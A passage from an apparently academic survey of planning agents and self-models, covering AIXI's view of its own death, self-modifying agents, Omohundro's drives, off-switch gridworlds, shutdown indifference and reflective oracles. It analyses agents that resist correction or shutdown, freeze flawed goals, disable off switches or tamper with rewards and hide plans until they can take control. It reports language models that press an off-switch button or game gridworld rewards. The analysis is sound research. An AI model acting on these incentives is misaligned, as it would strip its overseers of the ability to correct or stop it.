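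They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They also acknowledge that an agent looking for a way to die is itself dangerous.

### What AIXI comes to believe about its own mortality

These results concern an agent that already knows how dangerous its environment is. AIXI has to estimate the danger, and it only ever observes its own survival. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two programs, which are identical except that the agent has a 10% chance of dying at every step under one and never dies under the other. AIXI initially estimates a 5% chance of dying at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous program by 0.9. After 20 steps, that program has a weight of about 0.11 and the estimate has fallen to about 1%, although the real chance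 is still 10% if the dangerous program is the true one.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it actually takes falls to zero in the long run, however dangerous the environment is. Only the agent's death could raise the estimate, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

The result does not extend to actions that AIXI never takes. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so its estimate of that action's value does not change. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes how AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of actions it never tries.

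A near miss can therefore mislead AIXI about the anvil. If a falling hammer dents the computer's case and the rewards continue unchanged, AIXI gives more weight to programs in which such blows are harmless. A person watching would have to lower the reward after each blow to outweigh that evidence.

The missing probability may also have nothing to do with death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to read it as ignorance, since it arises when a program fails to produce a further prediction. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance of death. The Choquet integral, a rule for making decisions under such ignorance, gives AIXI's usual values as a special case, so we can't tell from those values which reading is right.

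Missing probability protects the computer from the anvil only if more of it is missing after a dangerous action than after a safe one. If 10% is missing after every action, all their values shrink by the same factor and the ranking does not change. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that an agent with no experience of its body's destruction has no reason to connect that event with the end of its percepts.

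### Putting the planner back into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) call the traditional agent "immortal" because nothing in its environment can alter or destroy it. They remove the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. This agent can predict that people will update its code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle.

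In the second stage, the environment does the agent's computing as well. The value of a history h is then

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ u(hπ) + V(hπ)],

where π is the agent's next state, ρ is the probability that the environment produces it, u is a score from 0 to 1 for the history so far, and γ is a weight for the time step. A designer chooses the initial program, of at most a certain length, that has the highest value. This is the only maximisation. AIXI's formula has a max at every later step, but here the physics of the environment determines what the agent does after the start, including whether there is still an agent.

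Their example is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and the score is 1 at every step when a certain pattern inside it, called its heart, is intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time. Survival is a final preference here because the score counts nothing else. Orseau and Ring also mention a score that counts live cells anywhere on the grid. With that score, the heart would matter only if it helped produce more live cells.

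The approach avoids the puzzles of self-reference because the designer computes a value for each candidate program and picks the best one, whether or not that program models itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that this requires a superintelligent designer who looks at the universe from outside, so the separation between planner and world reappears between the designer and the universe.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) add that the theory assumes so little that they doubt it is useful. They study a more direct repair called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and takes its own actions as given. Joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that would generate both, so its own behaviour is part of the world it has to explain.

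AIXI's real choices do not come from any such program, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple environment where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. They prove that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next percept, whereas ordinary AIXI learns the pattern.

If the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, the failure disappears and it learns any environment that follows fixed rules without randomness. Together, the two theorems imply that the original predictor fails because its probabilities repeatedly add up to less than 1, not because it keeps expecting the wrong percept. If the missing probability is read as a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues read it, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in an environment where it is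 perfectly safe.

Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself, and whether rescaling also works in environments with randomness. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself, though it still needs unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also have beliefs about their own choices.

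### Whether the omission removes the preference for continuing

Suppose AIXI plans the bridge from the earlier example, and an equally good replacement is ready to take over. AIXI's only reward comes on day 100 and is 1 if the bridge is finished and 0 if not. The chance of finishing is 0.86 whether or not the trench cuts AIXI's power, which is why the original planner's continuation value was zero.

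If AIXI's model does not connect the power cable with the end of its percepts, both routes score 0.86 and AIXI has no preference between them. With no replacement available, it could make the same mistake as the bridge planner that was missing from its own model, and greater planning skill would not prevent that mistake.

If experience has taught AIXI that cutting the cable would end its percepts, the route that cuts the power scores 0, because AIXI would never receive the reward for the finished bridge. AIXI's continuation value is 0.86 with or without the replacement. By the substitute test, this looks like a final preference for survival, but it arises only because the score counts the rewards AIXI receives, not the state of the bridge.

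Now suppose the firm gives a reward of 0 for a finished bridge and −1 for an unfinished one. An ordinary planner would rank its plans as before. AIXI values continuing at −0.14 and still values stopping at 0, so it chooses the trench that cuts its own power.

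## Planners that can change their own goals

AIXI's formula assumes that the same maximisation will pick every later action, whatever happens to the machine. This assumption fails for a robot that can reach its own circuits or a program that can edit its own files, because what it does today may change its goals tomorrow. Everitt, Filan and colleagues modelled such agents mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and compared those that foresee the change with those that do not.

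### How an action can change the agent

As with AIXI, the agent sends an action at each step and receives a percept. Its policy picks an action for every possible history. Its utility function gives each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent adds these numbers over time, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ once for every step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

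Each action in the model combines an ordinary move in the world, such as lifting an arm, with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent stays as it is if it chooses its current policy or utility function. Choosing a new utility function changes behaviour, as choosing a new policy does, because the later agent will do whatever scores best under the new function.

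Everitt and colleagues give the example of a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, the program assigns maximum utility to every position, including lost ones.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Whether typing the command looks attractive depends on who the program expects to choose its later moves, and on which utility function it uses to judge them. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, which can be written as

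hedonistic: Q = E_same [ Σ γ^(k−t) · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

ignorant: Q = E_same [ Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ) ]

realistic: Q = E_actual [ Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ) ]

Here t is the current step, the sum runs over every step k from t on, hₖ is the history up to step k, and uₜ is the current utility function. E_same is an average over futures in which the current policy chooses every action, however the agent has modified itself. E_actual is an average over futures in which each action is chosen by the policy the agent has at that step.

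A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and expects to go on acting as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could optimise the ignorant value function even if its world model includes self-modification, so the ignorance is in the value function and not necessarily in the world model. Agents designed as if their own actions could not affect them, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant.

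### Two games of chess

Suppose the chess program has two games left. Its utility for each game is its chance of winning, and it weights both games equally. Before the first game, it has three options.

The planner can play as usual and win each game with probability 0.6. It can free memory by overwriting part of its code, which raises its chance of winning the first game to 0.7, but the damaged program would win the second with probability only 0.2. Or it can play the first game as usual and also type the command that sets its utility function to 1. The altered program would have no reason to prefer good moves and would win the second game with probability 0.1.

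| Option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play as usual | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Overwrite some code | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| Set the utility function to 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, the ignorant agent overwrites its code, and the realistic agent plays as usual. The last column also gives the true expected number of wins, which is 0.7 for the hedonistic agent, 0.9 for the ignorant agent and 1.2 for the realistic agent.

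The ignorant agent damages itself for a gain of 0.1 because its formula leaves out the damage. It has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, because typing the command scores the same as playing as usual.

### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem for each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, setting its utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal. Each step is worth at most 1, so any future is worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the altered agent reaches this maximum whatever it does. The result still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts how its altered self would act, so foresight alone does not protect the original goal.

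The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world, even if only one of them modifies the agent. A policy that wrecks the agent may therefore be optimal, and the formula does not favour an optimal policy that leaves the agent intact.

The theorem for realistic agents is the reassuring one. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would respond badly to some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the bad response lowers the expected value at least slightly. The agent could avoid that loss by taking the same action in the world and keeping its original policy, so it never picks the new one.

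The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach. It allows harmless changes, such as switching to a faster version of the same program. Bill Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not modify its utility function. The newer theorem drops that condition. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which have an optimal policy that never modifies anything but have no reason to prefer it.

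The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that only the agent can change itself. It also assumes that modifications do not in themselves affect utility or the environment, and that the agent can combine any action in the world with any modification, or with none.

The chess example violates the last assumption, because the program can get the extra memory only by damaging its code. If the damaged program could still win the second game with probability 0.55, overwriting the code would score 0.7 + 0.55 = 1.25, and even the realistic agent would choose it.

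### What a realistic agent protects

A realistic agent protects its goal for the same reason the bridge planner spared its own server. In the second chess game, a program with the original goal is worth 0.6 and one with the altered goal is worth 0.1, so keeping the goal is worth 0.5. The utility function has no term for the goal itself, so the preference for keeping it is instrumental. A different program with the same goal and skill would be an equally good substitute, and the theorem allows the agent to turn itself into one.

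The same reasoning puts the agent in conflict with its designers when they want to change it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist correction if its original utility function was wrong. If the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent has reason to freeze it. The agent may also remove any random exploration they built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has an example in which an agent rewarded for gathering rocks preserves its reward function by staying away from the user, and keeps gathering rocks.

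A hedonistic agent is harder to predict once it has changed its utility function. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only about staying in operation to keep getting its perfect score. It might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave the exact conditions open, but the treatment of death in AIXI suggests that one condition is how the agent scores steps after shutdown. If those steps count as 0, survival is worth up to 1/(1 − γ), but if the constant utility function still returns 1 after shutdown, survival adds nothing.

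*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI would protect itself in advance if it expected to be able to give itself maximal reward at every future step. It would lose all that reward if people discovered the tampering and shut it down, so it would have reason to keep running, conceal its plans and wait until it could take control. The argument applies only to an AI that values the altered reward before making the change, as the hedonistic agent does. A realistic agent would give that reward no weight.

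### Omohundro's drives and the value of better planning

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued informally that AI systems would protect their goals. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He set out the reasoning in a talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system with almost any goal gains from improving its own software, because the improvement helps it from then on. But a mistake that slightly altered its goals would do harm for just as long. Such a system will therefore study itself before it changes anything, and will write its goals down explicitly so that later versions keep them. It will also resist being switched off. A chess robot, for example, would resist because being off would stop it from playing chess.

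If Omohundro is right, a capable planner that lacks a self-model will soon build one. His argument assumes that the planner can already reason about how its actions affect its future versions. The theorem about ignorant agents shows why this assumption matters. An ignorant agent could play superb chess and still assign no value to studying itself, because its formula never counts the loss from a bad modification. Omohundro's argument explains why a system with a little foresight about its future versions would try to gain more, but not how a system with none would acquire it.

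He also allows three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that the agent satisfies it by changing it. It might also take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this desire to its opponents to deter them. The realistic agent's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the environment does not react to the modification.

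Some writers on AI alignment reduce all of Omohundro's drives to one maxim, which they call P2B, for "plan to P2B better". They argue that a planner that cannot reach its goal in one obvious step has to leave the rest to a later planner, usually its own future self. The planner therefore does better if that later planner exists, has the same goal, knows more and has more resources. Self-preservation, goal preservation, learning and the pursuit of resources are all ways to provide more or better planners for the current goal. For example, someone walking through a building looks up from their phone so that they can find the door handle a moment later.

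One critic replied that it makes just as much sense to say that planning serves the pursuit of resources. The maxim's proponents accept that it is close to true by definition, because they count anything that behaves like a planner as one. Still, the maxim helps show when the drives should be absent. They serve no purpose under an open-loop plan that settles everything, and a chess program that considers only legal moves can't follow the maxim, because no move on the board affects the computer.

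### Whisky, an off switch and two learning rules

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned some of these questions into small tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent moves around a grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. The agents they tested learn by trial and error and do not search over plans, but their learning rules differ in much the same way as the ignorant and realistic value functions.

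In one grid, a flask of whisky stands near the route to a gold coin. Drinking it earns 5 points but makes most of the agent's later actions random. In another grid, the route passes through a tile that stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays there, losing points, until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route and step on a button that disables the interruption.

The researchers trained an algorithm called Rainbow with two different rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. With Q-learning, the agent values a move as if it will make the best possible moves afterwards. With Sarsa, it values a move as if it will make the moves it actually tends to make, including random ones. Suppose the safe route to the gold takes six steps and earns 44 points. Q-learning would value an equally long route that includes drinking the whisky at 49, because it ignores the random moves that follow the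 drink. In the experiment, Rainbow drank the whisky under Q-learning and learned to avoid it under Sarsa.

In the off-switch grid, Rainbow with Q-learning ignored the button, while A2C, which learns from its own actual behaviour, learned to press it. The assumption that led Rainbow to drink the whisky also stopped it from interfering with its off switch. This result depended on a small change to Rainbow's code, which made it learn from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had tried to take.

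Leike and colleagues also note that any agent that seeks reward has a reason to learn to avoid the whisky in one grid, because drinking it lowers the agent's own reward. In the other grid, pressing the button raises the reward, so the agent will never learn from reward alone to avoid it.

Recent tests on language models show a similar split. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the whisky to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only as an item worth 5 points. With fixed instructions, both models took it and finished with about 1 point. When they could reflect on the rewards from a few attempts, both learned to go round it and scored about 44. Claude kept pressing the off-switch button when it could reflect only on rewards, and stopped only when it also received a warning after each unsafe step. Gemini rarely pressed the button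 under any condition.

High scores in these grids can be misleading. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had four other models choose one step at a time, and all of them scored near or above the estimated maximum in the whisky grid. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87 points, more than the 44 that the safe route earns in Gallego's version, so it may often have drunk the whisky and reached the gold anyway. In the off-switch grid, the model with the best safety score wrongly treated the interruption tile as something to collect and moved onto it.

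### Imperfect planners, short horizons and a puzzle about timing

The realistic agent's theorem assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents whose expected value is within a small amount ε of the best possible. In the worst case, the value such an agent has lost by step t, measured from that step, grows as ε/γ^(t−1) up to the maximum possible loss.

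The growth comes from discounting. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a loss of 1.7 units of value from step 50 onwards is discounted to less than 0.01 at step 1, so the agent may accept a modification that causes it. By step 67 the loss could reach 10, the maximum possible. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, with the same ε, loses at most 0.2, and this limit does not grow. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would lose this much.

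An agent with a finite horizon has an instrumental reason to protect its goals only until that horizon ends. The chess program's score ends with the second game, so even the realistic version would be indifferent to getting a new utility function after that. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only changes that lower the score. An agent whose score counts only the present step has no instrumental reason to protect its goals.

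*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, questions whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it currently has, and an agent that drops a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it still has. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that AI systems may well judge all future states by their present values, as people roughly do, and would then preserve those values.

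That reply describes the realistic value function. A planner that ranks its options by that function will reject the chess command, which scores 0.7 against the alternative's 1.2, whether or not rationality requires it to. The timing argument is more persuasive as a reminder that designers choose the value function and that a system can be very capable without using the realistic one.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

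Since a realistic agent resists both correction and shutdown, some researchers have looked for scores that remove the incentive to resist. Leike and colleagues, following Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, ask for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. In Gallego's off-switch grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the route through the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. If an episode can last 100 steps, as in the original tests, an interrupted agent ends with −100. With a 0.5 chance of interruption, the direct route is worth 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 on average, which is less than 38, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button.

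One proposal lets an interrupted agent finish the episode in a simulation. If the agent earns the same reward there as it would have earned without the interruption, the direct route is worth 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 42 = 42, and the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can still use its self-model to predict the interruption, but its continuation value is zero because the interruption no longer affects its score.

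Indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the off switch working. If the button lay on a seven-step shortcut, pressing it would earn 43 points, and the agent would disable the switch to save one step. For the same reason, it would not spend a step repairing a broken switch.

An agent could also accept interruption because it is ignorant, meaning that it plans without considering that its reward function may change later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes such agents. They have no reason to stop people from correcting them, but by the theorem for ignorant agents, they also have no reason to avoid changing their own goals by accident.

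An agent that accepts a shutdown button may still resist other changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations of an agent designed to accept such a button. The agent still avoided creating successors whose reward functions would lead them to act differently. As long as there was any chance that the button would be pressed, it also had an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that would apply after a press. This helps the designers if they wrote that part correctly, but the agent will also protect any mistakes in it.

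## Planners that predict their own choices

A realistic agent protects its goals because it predicts how a changed version of itself would act. Self-prediction is useful even to a planner that nobody is going to change, because the value of a step often depends on what the planner does afterwards. A search that looks more than one step ahead therefore has to assume something about the planner's later choices.

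### The assumption inside a multi-step search

Suppose a navigation program is guiding a van. The southern road takes 15 minutes. The northern road leads to a junction where the van can turn left or right. One turn makes the whole trip 10 minutes and the other makes it 40. Which turn is faster depends on traffic that the program can detect only at the junction. Before then, each turn is equally likely to be the faster one.

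A standard search works backward from the end, finding the best turn for each state of the traffic. It therefore gives the northern road a time of 10 minutes and sends the van north. In effect, it predicts that the program will pick the fast turn at the junction. If the program has so little time to compute there that its chance of picking the fast turn is only 70%, the northern road takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 minutes on average, and the van should have gone south. In general, the northern road takes an average of 40 − 30p minutes, where p is the chance of picking the fast turn, so going north is faster on average only if p is above 5/6. Q-learning also assumes that the agent will make the best choice at later steps, which is why Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with it.

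Like AIXI's formula, the search assumes that the program will still be running when the van reaches the junction. If the phone's battery dies on the way, the driver has to guess, and the northern road then takes 25 minutes on average.

An open-loop plan needs neither assumption. Printed directions must specify a turn in advance, so a search over them estimates 25 minutes for the northern road and sends the van south. This removes the planner's later choices from the model, but also removes the chance of a 10-minute journey.

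### Why a planner cannot simulate itself exactly

An exact simulation of a planner would be the most accurate model of its choice, but a planner can't complete such a simulation as part of making that same choice. If the decision takes a million steps of computation, the simulation alone would take a million steps, and using the result would take more. The simulation would also have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end.

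Predicting a later decision is easier, but it can still take a lot of computation. A program that solves puzzles by searching four steps ahead models its next decision as the result of a three-step search, but when it makes that decision, it will search four steps ahead again. To predict the decision exactly, it would have to run a four-step search from every position it might reach next. If those searches also predicted the following decisions exactly, the predictions would have to continue to the end of the puzzle.

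Planners that predict each other face a similar regress. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two agents playing a game, each with a list of policies the other might follow. Agent 1's best policy may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it changes agent 2's predictions and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from agent 1's list. Each agent needs a list that already contains the other's best policy, given the other's own list. Theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, because an agent's predictions become accurate in the long run if it gives the true hypothesis at least some weight.

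Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a mathematical way around this problem in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Usually an oracle answers questions only about programs that do not consult it, so programs that do consult it need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, in the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?"

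A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always output 1 if it always answered no. The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold q, which is 0.5 here. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

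Reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and a program can approximate some of them with a series of guesses that eventually settles. Reflective AIXI uses such an oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if a program runs for ever without producing an output, the oracle may assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as AIXI's chance of death. An agent that relies on a reflective oracle can predict its own choices, but it therefore loses this way of representing its death.

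The framework offers another oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which does not reassign the missing probability. But all agents using it must start with the same weights on their hypotheses, and each can search only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Self-AIXI learns from its own record

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own choices by observing them. It starts with a weighted set of policies that it might be following and updates the weights after every action. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the weighted policies predict. Unlike AIXI, it maximises only over the present action.

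Suppose the navigation program works this way and has two policies in its set, one that always picks the fast turn and one that turns at random. With equal weights, it predicts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5 minutes for the northern road and sends the van south. If it then picks the fast turn at three other junctions, the odds of the first policy rise from 1:1 to 8:1. The predicted time for the northern road falls to about 11.7 minutes, and the program sends the next van north.

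A planner can save much computation by predicting its own later choices. With ten possible actions at each step, a full search six steps deep covers a million sequences. A one-step planner compares only the ten possible next actions and uses its self-model to predict the ones after that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares this approach with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict the moves its own search will recommend.

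Repeated one-step search can also approximate deeper search. At first, the self-model predicts the agent's behaviour poorly. As the agent acts, the self-model learns to predict actions chosen with one step of search. Searching one step on top of those predictions is then equivalent to about two steps of search, and once the self-model has learned to predict the new behaviour, the next one-step search is equivalent to about three.

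Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's real policy is among its candidates, which they did not establish. Reflective oracles can fill this gap. The proof also requires that the agent's loss from following its self-model instead of the best possible policy is not much larger after unusual actions than after its usual ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this condition fails when an agent weights its hypotheses by program length, as AIXI does. An agent can avoid the condition by searching further ahead as time goes on, but self-prediction then saves much less computation. For the most general planners, nobody has proved that a fixed amount of search plus self-prediction is enough.

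### One model for the planner and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. The embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combine the two. Each of their hypotheses, called a universe, describes how both the agent and its environment behave. The agent's model, ρ, is a weighted average of universes, and it supplies two kinds of prediction:

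ρ(a | h), the chance that the agent takes action a after history h

ρ(e | h, a), the chance that percept e follows that action

In this framework, ρ(a | h) is the self-model and ρ(e | h, a) is the environment model. After every action and every percept, the agent gives more weight to the universes that best predicted that action or percept. Unlike joint AIXI, the agent includes its own behaviour among its hypotheses, which an oracle makes possible.

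The one-step planner picks the action with the highest value of

Q₁(h, a) = E[(1 − γ)r + γV(hae)],

where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of carrying on as the self-model predicts. The factor 1 − γ just keeps values between 0 and 1. A k-step planner searches for the best action at each of the next k − 1 steps before it falls back on the self-model:

Qₖ(h, a) = E[(1 − γ)r + γ max Qₖ₋₁(hae, a′)],

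where the max is over the next action a′. A larger k means more search and less reliance on self-prediction.

An agent that searches over an unlimited horizon chooses by comparing every possible policy, which requires only the environment model and not the self-model. In this framework, then, a planner predicts its own choices as a substitute for search, and with unlimited computing power it would not need to. But even the agent with an unlimited horizon treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

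### When a choice is evidence about another agent

Two agents may behave alike because they run the same software or because they have independently found the same solution. Each agent's choice is then evidence of what the other will do. The usual illustration is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

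Now suppose the planner is not sure that the other player is a copy. It gives a weight of 0.6 to universes where the other is a copy and 0.4 to universes where the other is unrelated and cooperates half the time. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.6

defect: 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) + 3 × (0.4 × 0.5) = 1.4

so the planner cooperates. If the weight on a copy is 0.4 instead, the two payoffs change places and the planner defects. The switch comes at a weight of 0.5.

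*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also works through a repeated game in which each planner considers only the current round. If the planners are copies but each starts with a weight of only 0.4 on that possibility, both defect in the first round. Because a copy was certain to match the planner's choice and an unrelated player had only an even chance of doing so, the weight on a copy then rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, and both cooperate from the second round on.

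Planners with a lower starting weight may never get that far. Suppose a quarter of unrelated players would defect forever against a defector. After many rounds of mutual defection, only those unrelated players are still consistent with the record, and a planner cannot distinguish them from a copy by defecting again. Planners that start with a weight of 0.2 or less then defect in every round.

The planner's choice does not cause the other player's choice, and philosophers disagree about whether the planner should still take the correlation between them into account. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the planner takes it, while causal decision theory is based only on the action's effects. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a causal planner defects even against a known copy of itself. Cooperation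 therefore depends on the decision rule as well as the self-model. The framework adopts the evidential rule, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models estimate the kind of conditional probabilities it uses.

A planner without a self-model can also cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies whatever it does. Nothing it observes while playing against the copy will contradict this. If it gives the hypothesis enough weight, it will cooperate, because it wrongly expects its choice to cause the copy's choice. An observer could not tell from its cooperation whether it had a self-model.

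The case for linked beliefs is stronger for prediction. An agent's total prediction error, on a standard measure, is at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the weight it initially gave to the true universe. Suppose the true universe contains two copies of a complicated agent, and an agent with linked beliefs gives that universe a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Its error is then at most 20 bits. An agent with separate beliefs might give 2⁻²⁰ to its own policy and 2⁻²⁰ to an environment containing the same policy, for a combined weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a limit of 40 bits. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may be equal. But linked beliefs never predict worse than the separate beliefs derived from them when the error is averaged over universes according to their initial weights.

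### A self-model trained on past actions

These agents are mathematical ideals, but engineers have also built planners that model their own choices. In *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023) trained small neural networks to move an agent around a box, where it had to reach a goal while avoiding a predator. The agent could move in any direction, so it could not search every possible path. It needed a self-model to suggest which actions it might take in the future states it simulated.

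In one version, the network that chose the agent's unplanned, habitual actions also served as the self-model. In the other, the self-model was a separate network trained to imitate the agent's past actions. Both versions considered four possible first moves, then used the self-model to choose later moves, to a depth of four steps. Both switched at random between planned and habitual actions. A third agent took only habitual actions.

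| Setting | Habit alone | Habit network as self-model | Separate self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66% | 86% | 87% |
| Map of 20 units | 28% | 56% | 87% |
| Map of 30 units | 8% | 18% | 49% |
| Agent flees from a nearby predator by reflex | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Agent freezes near a predator by reflex | 42% | 72% | 81% |

The figures are the shares of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal. In the standard setting, the difference between the two self-models was not statistically significant, although results with the separate one varied less. The separate self-model did much better on larger maps, and Yoo and colleagues attribute this to better exploration.

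The reflexes test the self-model more directly. The habit network cannot predict them because they override it, but a separate self-model trained on past actions can. This self-model helped when the reflex was to freeze, which is harmful in this game, but it lowered the success rate by about five percentage points when the reflex was to flee.

All the results come from one simple environment. No agent planned without a self-model, so the experiment compares two self-models and does not measure the value of having one. The self-model also did not represent the agent's survival. It supplied likely actions and estimated how good each situation was, and the agent learned about the danger of being caught from the rewards.

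### Learning when to plan

Remote Agent had to schedule its planning runs because each one took hours. A language model plans by generating extra text, and it can choose at each turn whether to do so. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a system called SR²AM to make this choice. At each turn, a part of its reasoning called the configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without planning. A plan describes the current situation, then alternates proposed actions with predictions of what will follow. The same language model does all of this in text and also serves as the world model.

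The larger version has 30 billion parameters. To train it, the researchers took reasoning traces from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and had an annotating model mark where planning was needed and write out the plans. SR²AM learned from 10,787 such examples, then from trial and error on tasks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web search. The rewards depended on whether its answers were correct and followed the required format.

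On 11 benchmarks, it answered 71.3% of questions correctly on average. MiroThinker, a system of about the same size that does not regulate its planning, scored 74.2% but used about twice as much reasoning text.

Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of what the configurator contributes. Before the trial-and-error stage, the full system scored 66.6% and used 4,925 tokens, or pieces of text, per task. A version that had to plan at every turn scored 65.2% and used 5,451. A model trained on the original traces, with no added plans, scored 65.3% and used 3,844. Each score comes from 990 runs, so differences of one or two points could be chance. At this stage, the full system used fewer tokens than the version that planned at every turn, but more than the model trained without added plans.

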